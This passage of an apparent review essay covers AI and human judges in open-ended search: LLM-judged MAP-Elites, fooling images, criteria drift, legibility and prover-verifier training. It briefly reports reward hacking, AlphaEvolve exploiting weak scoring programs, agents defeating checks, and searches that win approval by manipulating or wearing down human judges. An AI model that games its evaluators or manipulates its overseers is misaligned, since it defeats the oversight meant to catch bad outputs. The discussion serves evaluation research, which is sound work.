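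The researchers ran this method and four simpler ones five times each, for 2,000 iterations per run. The new method had a significantly higher total than the others when they added up the best quality score in every bin. Six people, all co-authors or colleagues, then rated samples without knowing which method had produced them, and two people read each text. The table averages their answers over three writing tasks.

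| Method | Human score for quality and variety | Human rating of quality, out of 5 | AI and human agree on kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no search | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Same prompt, examples shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% |
| Search that keeps everything | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| Quality-diversity search with AI judge | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |

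The lead over a fixed prompt almost disappeared when people judged the texts, and they rated the fixed prompt's texts as better written. Each row covers only 15 texts, so the small differences mean little. But a studio that looked only at the AI's scores would have expected a clear improvement.

Agreement about category was better. Across the whole study, the AI chose the same category as a person 73% of the time, as often as two people agreed with each other. When both people agreed, the AI matched them 82% of the time.

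People's quality ratings generally rose with the AI's scores too, but not among texts that the AI scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the search finds features that raise the score without improving the text. MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring story in each bin, so a long search pushes the archive toward scores in that top range.

A cruder judge scored opinion pieces by their similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". It failed more obviously, as its highest-scoring texts ended up very similar to that phrase. In one matched comparison, people rated texts selected this way 1.7 out of 5 and texts selected by the language model 3.2.

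### Comparing a judge with mathematicians

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested AI judgments on a larger scale by comparing them with choices mathematicians had already made. The choices came from Mathlib, a library of mathematics with computer-checked proofs. Its contributors list the main results of each file, link some theorems from curated lists, and refer to some by name, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff treated each of these choices as a sign of interest.

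The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that rated how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. The alternative was a weighted sum of features that a program can compute, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement, or the depth of the chain of earlier results behind the proof. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a theorem mathematicians singled out above one they didn't single out from the same subfield, so guessing would score 0.5.

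| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement only | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Judge that reads the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All computable features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge and features together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features had an advantage because they included information about the proof and because Gangloff had fitted their weights to these same kinds of choices. When the judge could also read the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge having learned which results people teach and survey as landmarks.

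A judge might remember which theorems became famous instead of assessing how interesting they are. Gangloff tested this by having the judge predict which results authors would state in their introductions, using 1,418 papers posted after the model's release. It did slightly better on these than on older papers, so memory of the papers can't explain its success.

The judge had more trouble with close variants. For 1,467 chosen theorems, a language model wrote duller versions, such as special cases or weaker statements. With trivial variants left out, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. Using the features instead gave 62%, but mainly because some of them measured how well a theorem fitted the text before it, which was written to lead up to that theorem. Without those features, the figure was 33%, compared with 21% for guessing.

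This is a serious weakness because the search's basic step is to alter a copy of something in the archive. A judge of game levels, for example, will often compare levels that differ by only a pit or a platform. The judge was also close to chance on new definitions, scoring 0.549. Counting how often later work used a definition predicted mathematicians' choices better, at 0.677, so Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by their use.

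### Interest, value and harm

These judges assess whether something is new, well made, important or worth learning. They don't assess whether it could hurt anyone, so a filter for interest might favor a game level because it humiliates players in a new way.

None of the experiments above tested whether a judge can keep harmful artifacts out of an archive. Bradley and colleagues cite work in which a language model's critiques helped make another model's answers less harmful, but that doesn't show how such a judge would perform against a search that rewards novelty. Ecoffet and colleagues' selective discovery benchmark would test this more directly.

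The studio should keep the two filters separate because they need different rules. Wrongly rejecting a level as dull may lose a stepping stone, so the studio could follow OMNI and make dull levels rare instead of impossible. Accepting a harmful level may do much more damage, so the filter for harm should reject doubtful cases outright. Also, only the verdict on interest depends on what else is in the archive, because a level becomes less interesting but no less cruel once there are ten like it.

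### How a search exploits its judge

A search keeps whatever its AI judge accepts, including what the judge accepts by mistake, whereas the mathematicians in Gangloff's study weren't writing theorems to get a language model's approval.

Suppose the search produces 100,000 levels, and 1% of them deserve a place in the archive. A judge that accepts 90% of the good levels and only 2% of the rest would admit 900 good levels and 1,980 bad ones, so about 69% of the archive would be bad even though the judge seems reliable.

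The bad levels then become parents. If the search picks parents at random, about 69% of the next 100,000 candidates will be altered copies of bad levels. Many of these copies may inherit whatever got their parents past the judge. If one in five does, nearly 14,000 more bad levels will enter the archive in that round.

The 2% error rate may also be an underestimate if the studio measured it on ordinary levels. The search favors unfamiliar levels, and an AI judge, like a surrogate model, may do worse on those.

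Image researchers met this problem early. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) describes the Innovation Engine as a MAP-Elites search in which an image classifier's labels defined the cells and its confidence in a label served as the quality score. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used this arrangement with a network that could recognize 1,000 kinds of object, and hoped that recognizable pictures would evolve.

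Instead, the search found many "fooling images", which people could not recognize but the network labeled with over 99% confidence. Pictures evolved with the same kind of small drawing networks that Picbreeder uses reached a median confidence of 88% across all 1,000 categories. The picture labeled as a baseball had red stitching on a white background but no ball. The classifier had learned features that distinguish baseballs from other objects in photographs, so the search needed to supply only those features.

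The judge was of some use, since some of the pictures resembled their labels and a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum accepted images from the project. But the same search also produced the fooling images, and the judge's confidence score didn't distinguish them from the art.

That classifier is now very old, but newer judges have failed in similar ways, as with the high-scoring stories that people didn't prefer and the gray patterns in the Picbreeder replication. Evaluators written in ordinary code have loopholes too. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve in 2025 reported that it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the programs that scored its answers. For example, if a program checks a condition at only 1,000 points, an answer can break the condition between them and still pass. Some self-improving agents have also scored well by defeating a check instead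 of doing the work it was meant to measure.

### More judges and more training

The studio could require two judges to approve each level. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, they admit 810 good levels and about 40 bad ones, so less than 5% of the archive is bad. But if the second judge also approves half of the bad levels that the first one approved, 990 bad levels remain, and they still make up 55% of the archive.

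Nguyen and colleagues measured how often networks made the same mistakes. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave about 64% of the fooling images the same label as the first. For two networks of different designs, the figure was about 20%. Using different designs therefore reduces shared mistakes, but a search can still fool several networks at once. When the researchers scored images by the average confidence of three different networks, the search found images with at least 90% confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories.

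In the theorem study, two language-model judges agreed closely with each other, while the computable features added information that the judges missed. A studio that already uses a language model might therefore learn more from adding an automated player that tests the level than from adding a second language model.

Another remedy is to train the judge on the artifacts that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a network that recognized handwritten digits. They retrained it for 15 rounds, adding new fooling images each round, but the search could still produce images that the network misclassified with 99.99% confidence.

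Retraining worked better on the network that classifies 1,000 kinds of object, where the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures in the category it had learned for fooling images. It had partly learned to recognize the style of the drawing networks. A judge of levels could likewise learn to reject everything that looks computer-generated, including good levels.

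### Audits and quarantine

People can check a sample of what the judge admits. In the example above, a designer who played 100 randomly chosen levels from the archive, at five minutes each, would find about 69 bad ones in about eight hours, which would make the problem obvious. As in tests of a surrogate model, the sample should come from the newest entries. It should also include some of the judge's highest-rated levels, in case a top score no longer indicates a good level.

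Rare faults are much harder to find. If one admitted level in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 will contain no dangerous levels about 90% of the time. The studio would need to check around 3,000 levels for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding good levels that the judge rejected takes about as much work, since only 100 of the 97,120 rejected levels in the example were good.

Audits also come too late if the search has already used bad levels as parents for new ones. The studio could prevent this by holding new levels in quarantine, a separate store from which the search can't choose parents. A level would move to the main archive only after a person or a different kind of judge had approved it. However, having people play all 2,880 admitted levels would take 240 hours.

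The studio could do less testing by playing a sample from each batch and releasing the batch if the sample looks good. In the example, the sample would fail, and the studio would then have to sort the batch by hand or throw away 900 good levels with the bad ones. Quarantine also slows the search, because valuable stepping stones have to wait too, and it can't undo harm done while someone was testing the level.

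### Updating the judge during the search

A fixed judge gives the search unlimited time to find its weaknesses. But if the judge changes constantly, nobody can tell whether the artifacts improved or the standard moved. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, handle this by dividing the search into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen judge scores all the work that depends on it.
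2. The search also evolves rival judges and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers with recorded decisions to accept or reject.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best rival replaces the judge if it has a higher cautious estimate of accuracy on that set.
4. The program erases every score that depended on the old judge, and rescores old work only when the search needs it.

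The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers. A judge with 8 right answers out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73. This stops a rival judge from replacing the current one after a few lucky answers.

In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers and other agents reviewed them. A reviewer from a search with a fixed standard accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The search then selected a reviewer that accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. This reviewer judged 80% of the test papers correctly, somewhat fewer than the reviewer from the fixed-standard search.

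Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and the experiment didn't establish this. The reward also counts every accepted AI paper as a mistake, so it would penalize a reviewer for accepting an excellent one.

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by a writer that had evolved alongside its reviewers, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a search of similar cost that used a fixed judge. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the co-evolved writer ranged from 2% to 81%, and no human reviewed the papers. The co-evolved writer had become better at satisfying AI reviewers, but its papers may or may not have been better.

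The results for mathematical proofs were also mixed. The best evolved prover had a higher average grade than an existing human-designed system (4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07), but it earned full marks on fewer proofs (48%, compared with 55%). Its higher average also disappeared when the researchers left their own evolved grader out of the panel.

The fixed test set checks replacement judges against known answers, but it covers only the kinds of artifact that existed when someone assembled it. If the studio tests new judges only on last year's levels, it could adopt one that can't assess the first level that lets players rewrite the rules. Before each replacement, the studio should therefore also test the old judge and the candidates against players' verdicts on the newest levels.

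## Checking the human judges for surface appeal and drift

Players' verdicts can correct an AI judge only if the studio knows what they measure. A player who picks a level may simply like it at first sight. The player may also endorse it, meaning they still approve of it once they understand it. Neither response shows how useful the level will be to the search, because that depends on the levels later derived from it.

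The studio has to measure separately whether players like a level, whether they endorse it, and whether it leads to better levels. Clicks can measure liking, but players may love a level full of treasure chests until they learn that the chests are rigged to keep them playing. To measure endorsement, the studio has to explain the level and ask again. Players may endorse a slow tutorial that nobody would pick for fun. Players may neither like nor endorse the clumsy level with the first moving platform, yet it may still become an ancestor of the studio's best work. To measure that kind of usefulness, the studio has to wait and see what descends from the level.

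### What quick choices select for

Interactive searches usually record only the user's click. *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack, 2011) describes EvoEco, an online art program that grew 16 small pictures on the screen at once. Users could click on a picture before it had finished growing, and the program counted the unfinished picture as their choice.

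Thousands of quick choices can push a search in a consistent direction. For *µµµTunes*, Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014) evolved a population of 100 melodies by asking website visitors which of two they preferred. About 7,000 votes produced 45 generations. The researchers measured a melody's variety by its entropy,

H = −[p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ],

where each p is the share of the melody's steps that use a particular interval. A melody that uses four intervals equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that repeats a single interval has an entropy of 0. Compared with a control run in which coin flips replaced the votes, the melodies became simpler and more repetitive, but their rhythms became more varied.

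Sidorov and colleagues conclude that people favor straightforward melodies and varied rhythms. But the first melodies jumped around at random and all their notes had the same length, so voters may just have been moving pitch and rhythm toward what they were used to hearing.

In DarwinTunes, a larger and much longer experiment, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012, *Evolution of music by public choice*) bred short loops of music for 2,513 generations, guided by 6,931 listeners. The population held 100 loops. In each generation, listeners rated 20 of them without seeing one another's ratings, and the ten rated highest had offspring.

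Afterwards, people rated loops from different generations side by side. They didn't know which generation a loop came from, according to Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012). Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that average appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then leveled off. Because the same people rated old and new loops together, the rise can't have come from judges growing more generous over the years.

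The plateau might suggest that popular taste soon runs out of things to like, but the researchers traced it to another cause. They used the Price equation, a general description of evolution, which in simplified form is

change in average appeal = gain from selection + change from parents to offspring.

Suppose the loops that listeners choose as parents score 0.3 points above the average, but their offspring score 0.3 points below the parents because recombination breaks up whatever made each loop work. The average then stays the same even though listeners are still choosing well. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* attributes the plateau mostly to loops passing on their qualities less faithfully over time.

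DarwinTunes shows that selecting music by strangers' quick ratings can improve the quick ratings it gets from other strangers. It measured liking at both stages, so it provides no evidence about endorsement. Scientific American quotes one verdict that the loops are listenable and danceable, but "you don't want to listen to them all night".

### Useful pictures that nobody picks

Kowaliw and colleagues' study separates liking from usefulness more clearly. In every generation, EvoEco filled 15 of its 16 places with offspring of the picture the user had just chosen. The remaining picture came from one of three methods, assigned to each user at random.

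One method added a random picture. Another added the picture least like those in the program's memory. The third used a creativity measure, which scores a picture by its potential offspring. For this measure, the program made ten altered copies of each of 16 candidates and described every copy by its variation in hue, its variation in saturation and its spread of brightness. It then searched for a region of this feature space that contained many of a candidate's copies but none of 1,200 pictures in its memory. It added the candidate with the most copies in such a region.

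Ninety-six people evolved a picture and rated the results from 1 (best) to 5. The table shows their average ratings.

| Method for the extra picture | Users | Final picture: appealing | Final picture: interesting | Suggestions: creative | Suggestions: novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 2.31 | 2.34 | 2.77 | 2.72 |
| Creativity measure | 41 | 2.10 | 1.89 | 2.23 | 2.42 |
| Greatest difference | 25 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.13 | 3.43 |

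Users seldom picked the pictures that the creativity measure added, yet the method that used the measure had the best average on every question. A studio that evaluated the measure by counting clicks would have dropped it.

EvoEco sometimes crossed the chosen picture with whichever one had previously occupied a place on the screen. Under the program's settings, this gave an unpicked picture roughly a one in five chance of passing on some of its features.

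The advantage over random pictures is uncertain. It came closest to significance for how interesting the final picture was (p = 0.09) and how creative the suggestions were (p = 0.08), but neither result met the usual threshold of 0.05. (The paper's results table labels the first rating "novel", although the survey asked about interest.) The differences in appeal weren't significant either. The evidence against choosing the most different picture is stronger. People rated that method's suggestions as the most repetitive, and Kowaliw and colleagues think it kept undoing the users' selections.

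The users were also an unusual group. About half had some involvement in electronic art, and around 40% of those who started the survey did not finish it.

### Judges who can see what others chose

DarwinTunes hid other people's ratings, but many websites display them. Picbreeder, for example, put its top-rated pictures where visitors would see them first. Such a list can reinforce itself, because people look at the items on it and rate them, which keeps them there.

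*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this effect on 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

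Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. The researchers measured this unpredictability by averaging the difference in a song's share of downloads across every pair of worlds. If a song had 8% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference for that pair would be 6 percentage points.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who saw download counts got a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, and the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. The best songs, as judged by people who chose independently, never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

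*Leading the Herd astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants that displayed false counts reversing the songs' true order of popularity. The paper reports that the false popularity became real over time for most songs.

If the studio shows its testers a list of favorite levels, it may mistake an early lead for quality. It could hide the ratings until a tester has answered and show levels in random order. It could also divide the testers into several groups that can't see each other's choices. A level that wins in one group and fails in the others probably owes much of its success to luck. But these precautions only give a more accurate measure of what testers like. Salganik and colleagues also measured quality by popularity, among people who chose alone.

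### The case for following appeal

Picbreeder was productive because its users followed whatever appealed to them. Nobody who bred from a picture of a face could have known that a car would descend from it. If Picbreeder had asked users to justify each choice or predict its value, they would probably have discarded many of the stepping stones. Liking something at least gives people a reason to keep it when nobody can foresee its use.

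This is a good argument for choosing parents by appeal, but it depends on people liking different things and being able to branch off independently. A shared ranking weakens both conditions. In Earle and colleagues' replication, model raters with identical preferences filled a top-rated list with soda-can lids. The argument also doesn't justify using appeal to decide which artifacts to release or act on, because players bear the consequences if a level turns out to be manipulative.

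The studio could therefore breed from levels that testers like and require endorsement before it publishes any of them. It should also breed from a few levels that nobody picked, as EvoEco effectively did.

### Artifacts that come with a description

A search that selects for human approval can exploit people's mistakes, much as it exploits an AI judge's. The risk is greater when a language model writes part of what the judge sees. Suppose each self-modifying coding agent submits a summary of its changes. If reviewers more often approve agents whose summaries sound confident, the search will favor confident summaries whether or not the code improves. A game level that displays praise for the tester's skill could gain an advantage in the same way.

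The studio can test for this by planting faults in the code. Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults when they see only the code. If they find 8 when they also read the agent's summary, the summary is raising approval by distracting them from problems. If they find 17, it is helping them understand the code. The approval rate alone can't distinguish these cases, since a helpful summary and a misleading one can both raise it.

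### Why the judge can't stay fixed

Even a careful judge changes during a long search, because open-ended search needs an observer who learns from its artifacts. A studio can stop an AI judge from changing for a while by freezing it, but it can't do this with human testers.

Their standards may change along with their knowledge. People who grade the outputs of language models often revise their criteria as they go, which researchers call criteria drift. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, explain how this can happen. In their account, a person judges artifacts against a target, which is whatever the person currently counts as success, and the next target depends on the whole history of the interaction:

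Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ)

Here G is the target, H is everything that has happened so far, and Φ is the process by which the person updates the target. Fourati and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. Seeing artifacts can *reveal* a preference the person already had but couldn't put into words. It can *refine* a vague aim into specific criteria. It can also *constitute* a new target, as when a designer who wanted a minimalist look comes to care more about accessibility.

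In Fourati and colleagues' main example, someone asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop. After seeing several, the person realizes that a warm neighborhood café would be better. A perfect predictor could have produced the café at once, but Fourati and colleagues argue that the person might then have rejected it, because they wouldn't yet have made the comparisons that led them to prefer it.

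Predicting a long series of such changes would also be hard. A program that correctly predicted each change of mind 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get 20 in a row right only about 36% of the time.

On this account, not every change is an improvement. A person's target can stop changing without the person endorsing it, and they can be satisfied with an artifact that meets a standard they no longer hold. So when a panel's verdicts stop changing, the studio still has to check whether the panel endorses its own standard.

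### Understanding, habituation and influence

A tester who rejected a level may later accept it for one of several very different reasons. The tester may have discovered that the floor pattern marks the invisible walls, which makes the level fair. Or the tester may have played 50 levels that mock the player and stopped noticing the insults. Or the system's descriptions may have persuaded the tester that mockery is a sign of sophisticated design.

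All three look the same in the archive because the tester clicks "accept" each time. Some interactive searches allow for changing preferences by giving recent answers more weight. If an answer loses 10% of its weight in every round, one from ten rounds ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. This helps the search adapt to a tester who has learned something, but it adapts equally to one who has become numb.

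The problem becomes more serious if the system can influence what its judges want. A search that rewards approval can then succeed either by making better levels or by making the testers easier to please. Using the testers' original standards would prevent this manipulation but ignore what they have learned since, while using their latest standards would count successful manipulation as progress.

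Fourati and colleagues consider a related case, in which an AI system predicts what a person would eventually endorse and then supplies whatever explanation wins the person over. They note that different explanations and histories can lead someone to the same target. If so, the person's final approval can't show whether they were persuaded fairly. The studio could ask its testers at the start which influences they would accept. Most would probably accept learning how the levels work but not being worn down by repetition.

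### Approval with an expiry date

The artifacts change along with the judges, so an approval can go out of date even if the testers' standards don't move. Sheth and colleagues express this in terms of harm. If h(A) is the harm associated with artifact A, and Mₜ is what the observer knows at time t, the estimated risk is

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ].

As with alignment loss, certification fails if one artifact stays within a risk threshold ε and a later one exceeds it. Suppose ε is 0.05. If level 10 has an estimated risk of 0.02 and level 40 has one of 0.09, the approval of level 10 was correct but doesn't cover level 40. This rules out the common shortcut of testing a system once and treating everything it makes afterwards as safe.

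This definition doesn't prove that a failure will happen. Open-ended search guarantees that some later artifacts will be harder to predict, but they may be harmless. Concluding that a dangerous one will eventually appear would require a further argument about what the search can reach.

Sheth and colleagues also point out that individually aligned components can produce harmful results when they interact. For example, a level that teases the player may be funny on its own but may become cruel when 30 like it appear in a row. The studio should therefore test whole games as well as single levels. It should also attach each approval to an exact version of the artifact and record the date, who judged it, and what they knew.

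### Comparing an old panel with a fresh one

To detect drift in its judges, the studio needs a fixed set of levels for them to judge again. Suppose it stores exact copies of 200 levels, including some it expects the panel to reject. In January its panel accepts 40 of them, and in June the same panel accepts 70. A fresh panel, recruited in June in the same way and given the same instructions, accepts 42.

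The levels are identical, so the 30 extra acceptances must come from the judges or the conditions of the test. A general change in players' tastes probably doesn't explain them, because the fresh panel accepted only two more levels than the original panel did in January, a difference that could easily be chance. The most likely explanation is that six months with the search changed how the original panel judges levels.

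The gap of 28 levels between the two June panels is larger than chance variation across 200 levels would usually produce. But if each panel has only three members, one lenient judge could account for much of the gap. The studio should look at each judge's answers separately and, if it can, repeat the test with another fresh panel.

The studio should also count how many verdicts changed. The panel could have gone from 40 to 70 by adding 30 levels and dropping none, or by adding 60 and dropping 30. The second pattern would suggest that the panel had adopted a different standard, not just a more generous one. Some of the change may also come from the panel having seen these levels in January. The studio can check this by holding back a similar set of levels from the panel until June.

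None of this shows that the fresh panel is right. Its members haven't made the original panel's comparisons, so they may reject a good level, just as the person in Fourati and colleagues' example might have rejected the café. The figure of 42 can help us locate the cause of the change, but we can't use it to tell whether the change was for the better.

To tell learning from habituation, the studio needs levels whose faults it already knows, either because it planted them or because outside testers found them through long play. Suppose 50 of the 200 have such faults. The same total of 70 could then arise in two ways:

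| Levels accepted | January | June, if the panel learned | June, if it became habituated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound levels, of 150 | 34 | 67 | 55 |
| Faulty levels, of 50 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 70 | 70 |

A panel that has learned accepts more of the good levels and still rejects the faulty ones, while a habituated panel accepts more of both. Real results may well fall between these patterns, because people can learn about some features while becoming habituated to others.

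Whether a level is cruel is harder to settle, because people may disagree about what counts as a fault. The studio could recruit two more fresh panels. An outsider would teach one how the levels work, including the arguments against them, and the other would play 100 similar levels without any explanation. If the taught panel accepts about 70 of the 200 levels and the other still accepts about 42, knowledge probably explains the original panel's change. If only the panel that played the extra levels becomes more accepting, habituation is the more likely explanation.

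Both panels might become more accepting, since people also learn by playing. The studio could then ask them to predict how ordinary players will react to new levels. Better predictions would suggest learning. The studio could also retest the original panel after a few weeks away from the search, because habituation often fades faster than knowledge. It could give another panel only the system's own descriptions to check for influence by the system.

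The studio can quarantine the newly accepted kinds of level until it has the results. It will also need to extend the comparison set as new kinds appear. It could add 50 recent levels every few months and have both an experienced and a fresh panel judge them when they are added, while keeping the original 200 unchanged.

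## Measuring the cost of artifacts people can learn from

A studio can explain a level to its judges only if they can learn how it works. The search may find better levels that nobody can follow, and a studio that excludes them gives up some quality. This loss is the legibility cost, which the studio can measure by running the search twice, with and without the exclusion.

### Two searches on the same budget

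The first search may keep anything that scores well. In the second, a level enters the archive only if people can learn from it. Once both have used the same amount of computing, B,

cost(B) = best score in the free search − best score in the restricted search.

Suppose the score is again the number of routes, and the studio wants its designers to learn the trick that makes a level work. After studying a level, a designer must build a different one that uses the same trick. If the free search finds a level with 20 routes and the restricted search finds one with 16, the restriction lowers the best score by four routes.

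The computing budget has to cover everything the computers do. If the restricted search uses a third of its computing to write explanations, it can test fewer levels, and the comparison should include any resulting loss. The studio should count the designers' hours separately, because buying more computers doesn't give designers more time. It should also run both searches several times, since one lucky run could account for four routes. Finally, it should compare the searches at several budgets, because they may look equally good after a day but differ after a month.

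The cost also depends on who has to learn and how much help they get. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Who has to learn | Lesson | Best level in restricted search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New designers | 10 minutes alone | 12 routes | 8 |
| New designers | An hour with a teacher | 16 routes | 4 |
| Experienced designers | 10 minutes alone | 17 routes | 3 |
| Experienced designers | An hour with a teacher | 19 routes | 1 |

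Requiring legibility can lose the same search eight routes or one, depending on the readers, the lesson and the time allowed, so the number of routes lost means little without a description of all three.

Part of the loss comes from testing every artifact. When the restricted search discards an unreadable level, it also loses any readable descendants that level might have had. The studio could run a third search that keeps unreadable levels as parents but never releases them. This search would probably lose less, but people could no longer follow how the released levels came about.

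None of the studies discussed here makes exactly this comparison. Some measure how much people can learn from a system that outperforms them, and others measure what a system loses when its answers have to be readable.

### What professionals learned from Go programs

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and other superhuman Go programs became available over the next year. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns. They then compared the player's chances of winning after the actual move with the chances after KataGo's preferred move.

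The quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the first move that made a game differ from all earlier games scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves. Afterward, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap shrank to about 0.09.

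The players had probably learned something more general than the programs' moves, since memorization can't easily explain what Shin and colleagues found. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that no one has seen before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line.

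The study has no control group of professionals who never saw the programs, so other changes in those years may have contributed to the gain. It covers only the first 60 moves of each game. A Go program also scored the moves, and if such programs overrate the same moves, players who copied those moves would appear to improve. Even if the whole gain is real, it shows how far people moved toward the programs' level of play, not how much of the remaining gap they could learn to close.

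### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals had years to work out what the programs were doing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract ideas from the chess version of AlphaZero and teach them directly to people. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from alternatives. They used an idea only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if a second AI system chose better moves after training on examples of it.

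Four top grandmasters, including Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, then solved puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages and the total number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Puzzles solved |
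|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where it would provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then moved it back to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's defenses enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. This grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this theme before the lesson and in two of four new ones afterward.

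Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The gain is encouraging, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier, and nobody solved both sets without the lesson in between. One lesson also failed, when a grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material missed it in a later puzzle on the same theme. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned. The researchers also gave them a fixed amount of time and suggest that more might have helped.

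The two tests make it hard to estimate from the study what is lost by using only ideas people can learn. Schut and colleagues taught only ideas that another AI system could learn, and they didn't measure how well AlphaZero would play using only those ideas. A full measurement would have to include the playing strength AlphaZero loses without its other ideas.

### Passing a discovery on

An idea that four grandmasters understand can still disappear if they can't teach it to others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people keep a machine's strategy after the machine is gone. They paid 1,155 people to choose ten-move routes through small networks whose links added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. Most people avoided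 the losses and never reached those links.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had practiced on 1,000 networks. Each player in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, picked one, and watched and copied that player's moves before trying alone. Players knew that some of the others might be machines but not which ones.

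Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that started with machines, 90% of second-generation players chose a machine to learn from. Nine of those 15 populations still had the strategy in the final generation, and the other six had lost it. In each later generation of those populations, about 30% to 50% of the people could also describe the strategy in writing, which means many of them understood what they were copying.

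Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts if it is hard for people to find, easy enough for them to pass on, and visibly better than the alternatives. In their computer simulation, including machines no longer helped when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer.

The condition of visible superiority is hard to meet in open-ended search, because a stepping stone often has no advantage that anyone can see yet. People may therefore have little reason to keep teaching it. The strategy in the experiment also fits into one sentence, unlike most useful programs or proofs. The studio could run a similar test by teaching a trick to one group of designers, having each group teach the next, and testing the fourth. If only the first group can use the trick, the studio will have to keep paying for lessons or lose the trick when those designers leave.

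### The price of an answer people can check

People usually can't learn from an answer they can't follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how easily people could check a language model's solutions to grade-school math problems. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

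OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested readability by giving people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The main study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 judges. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

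1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
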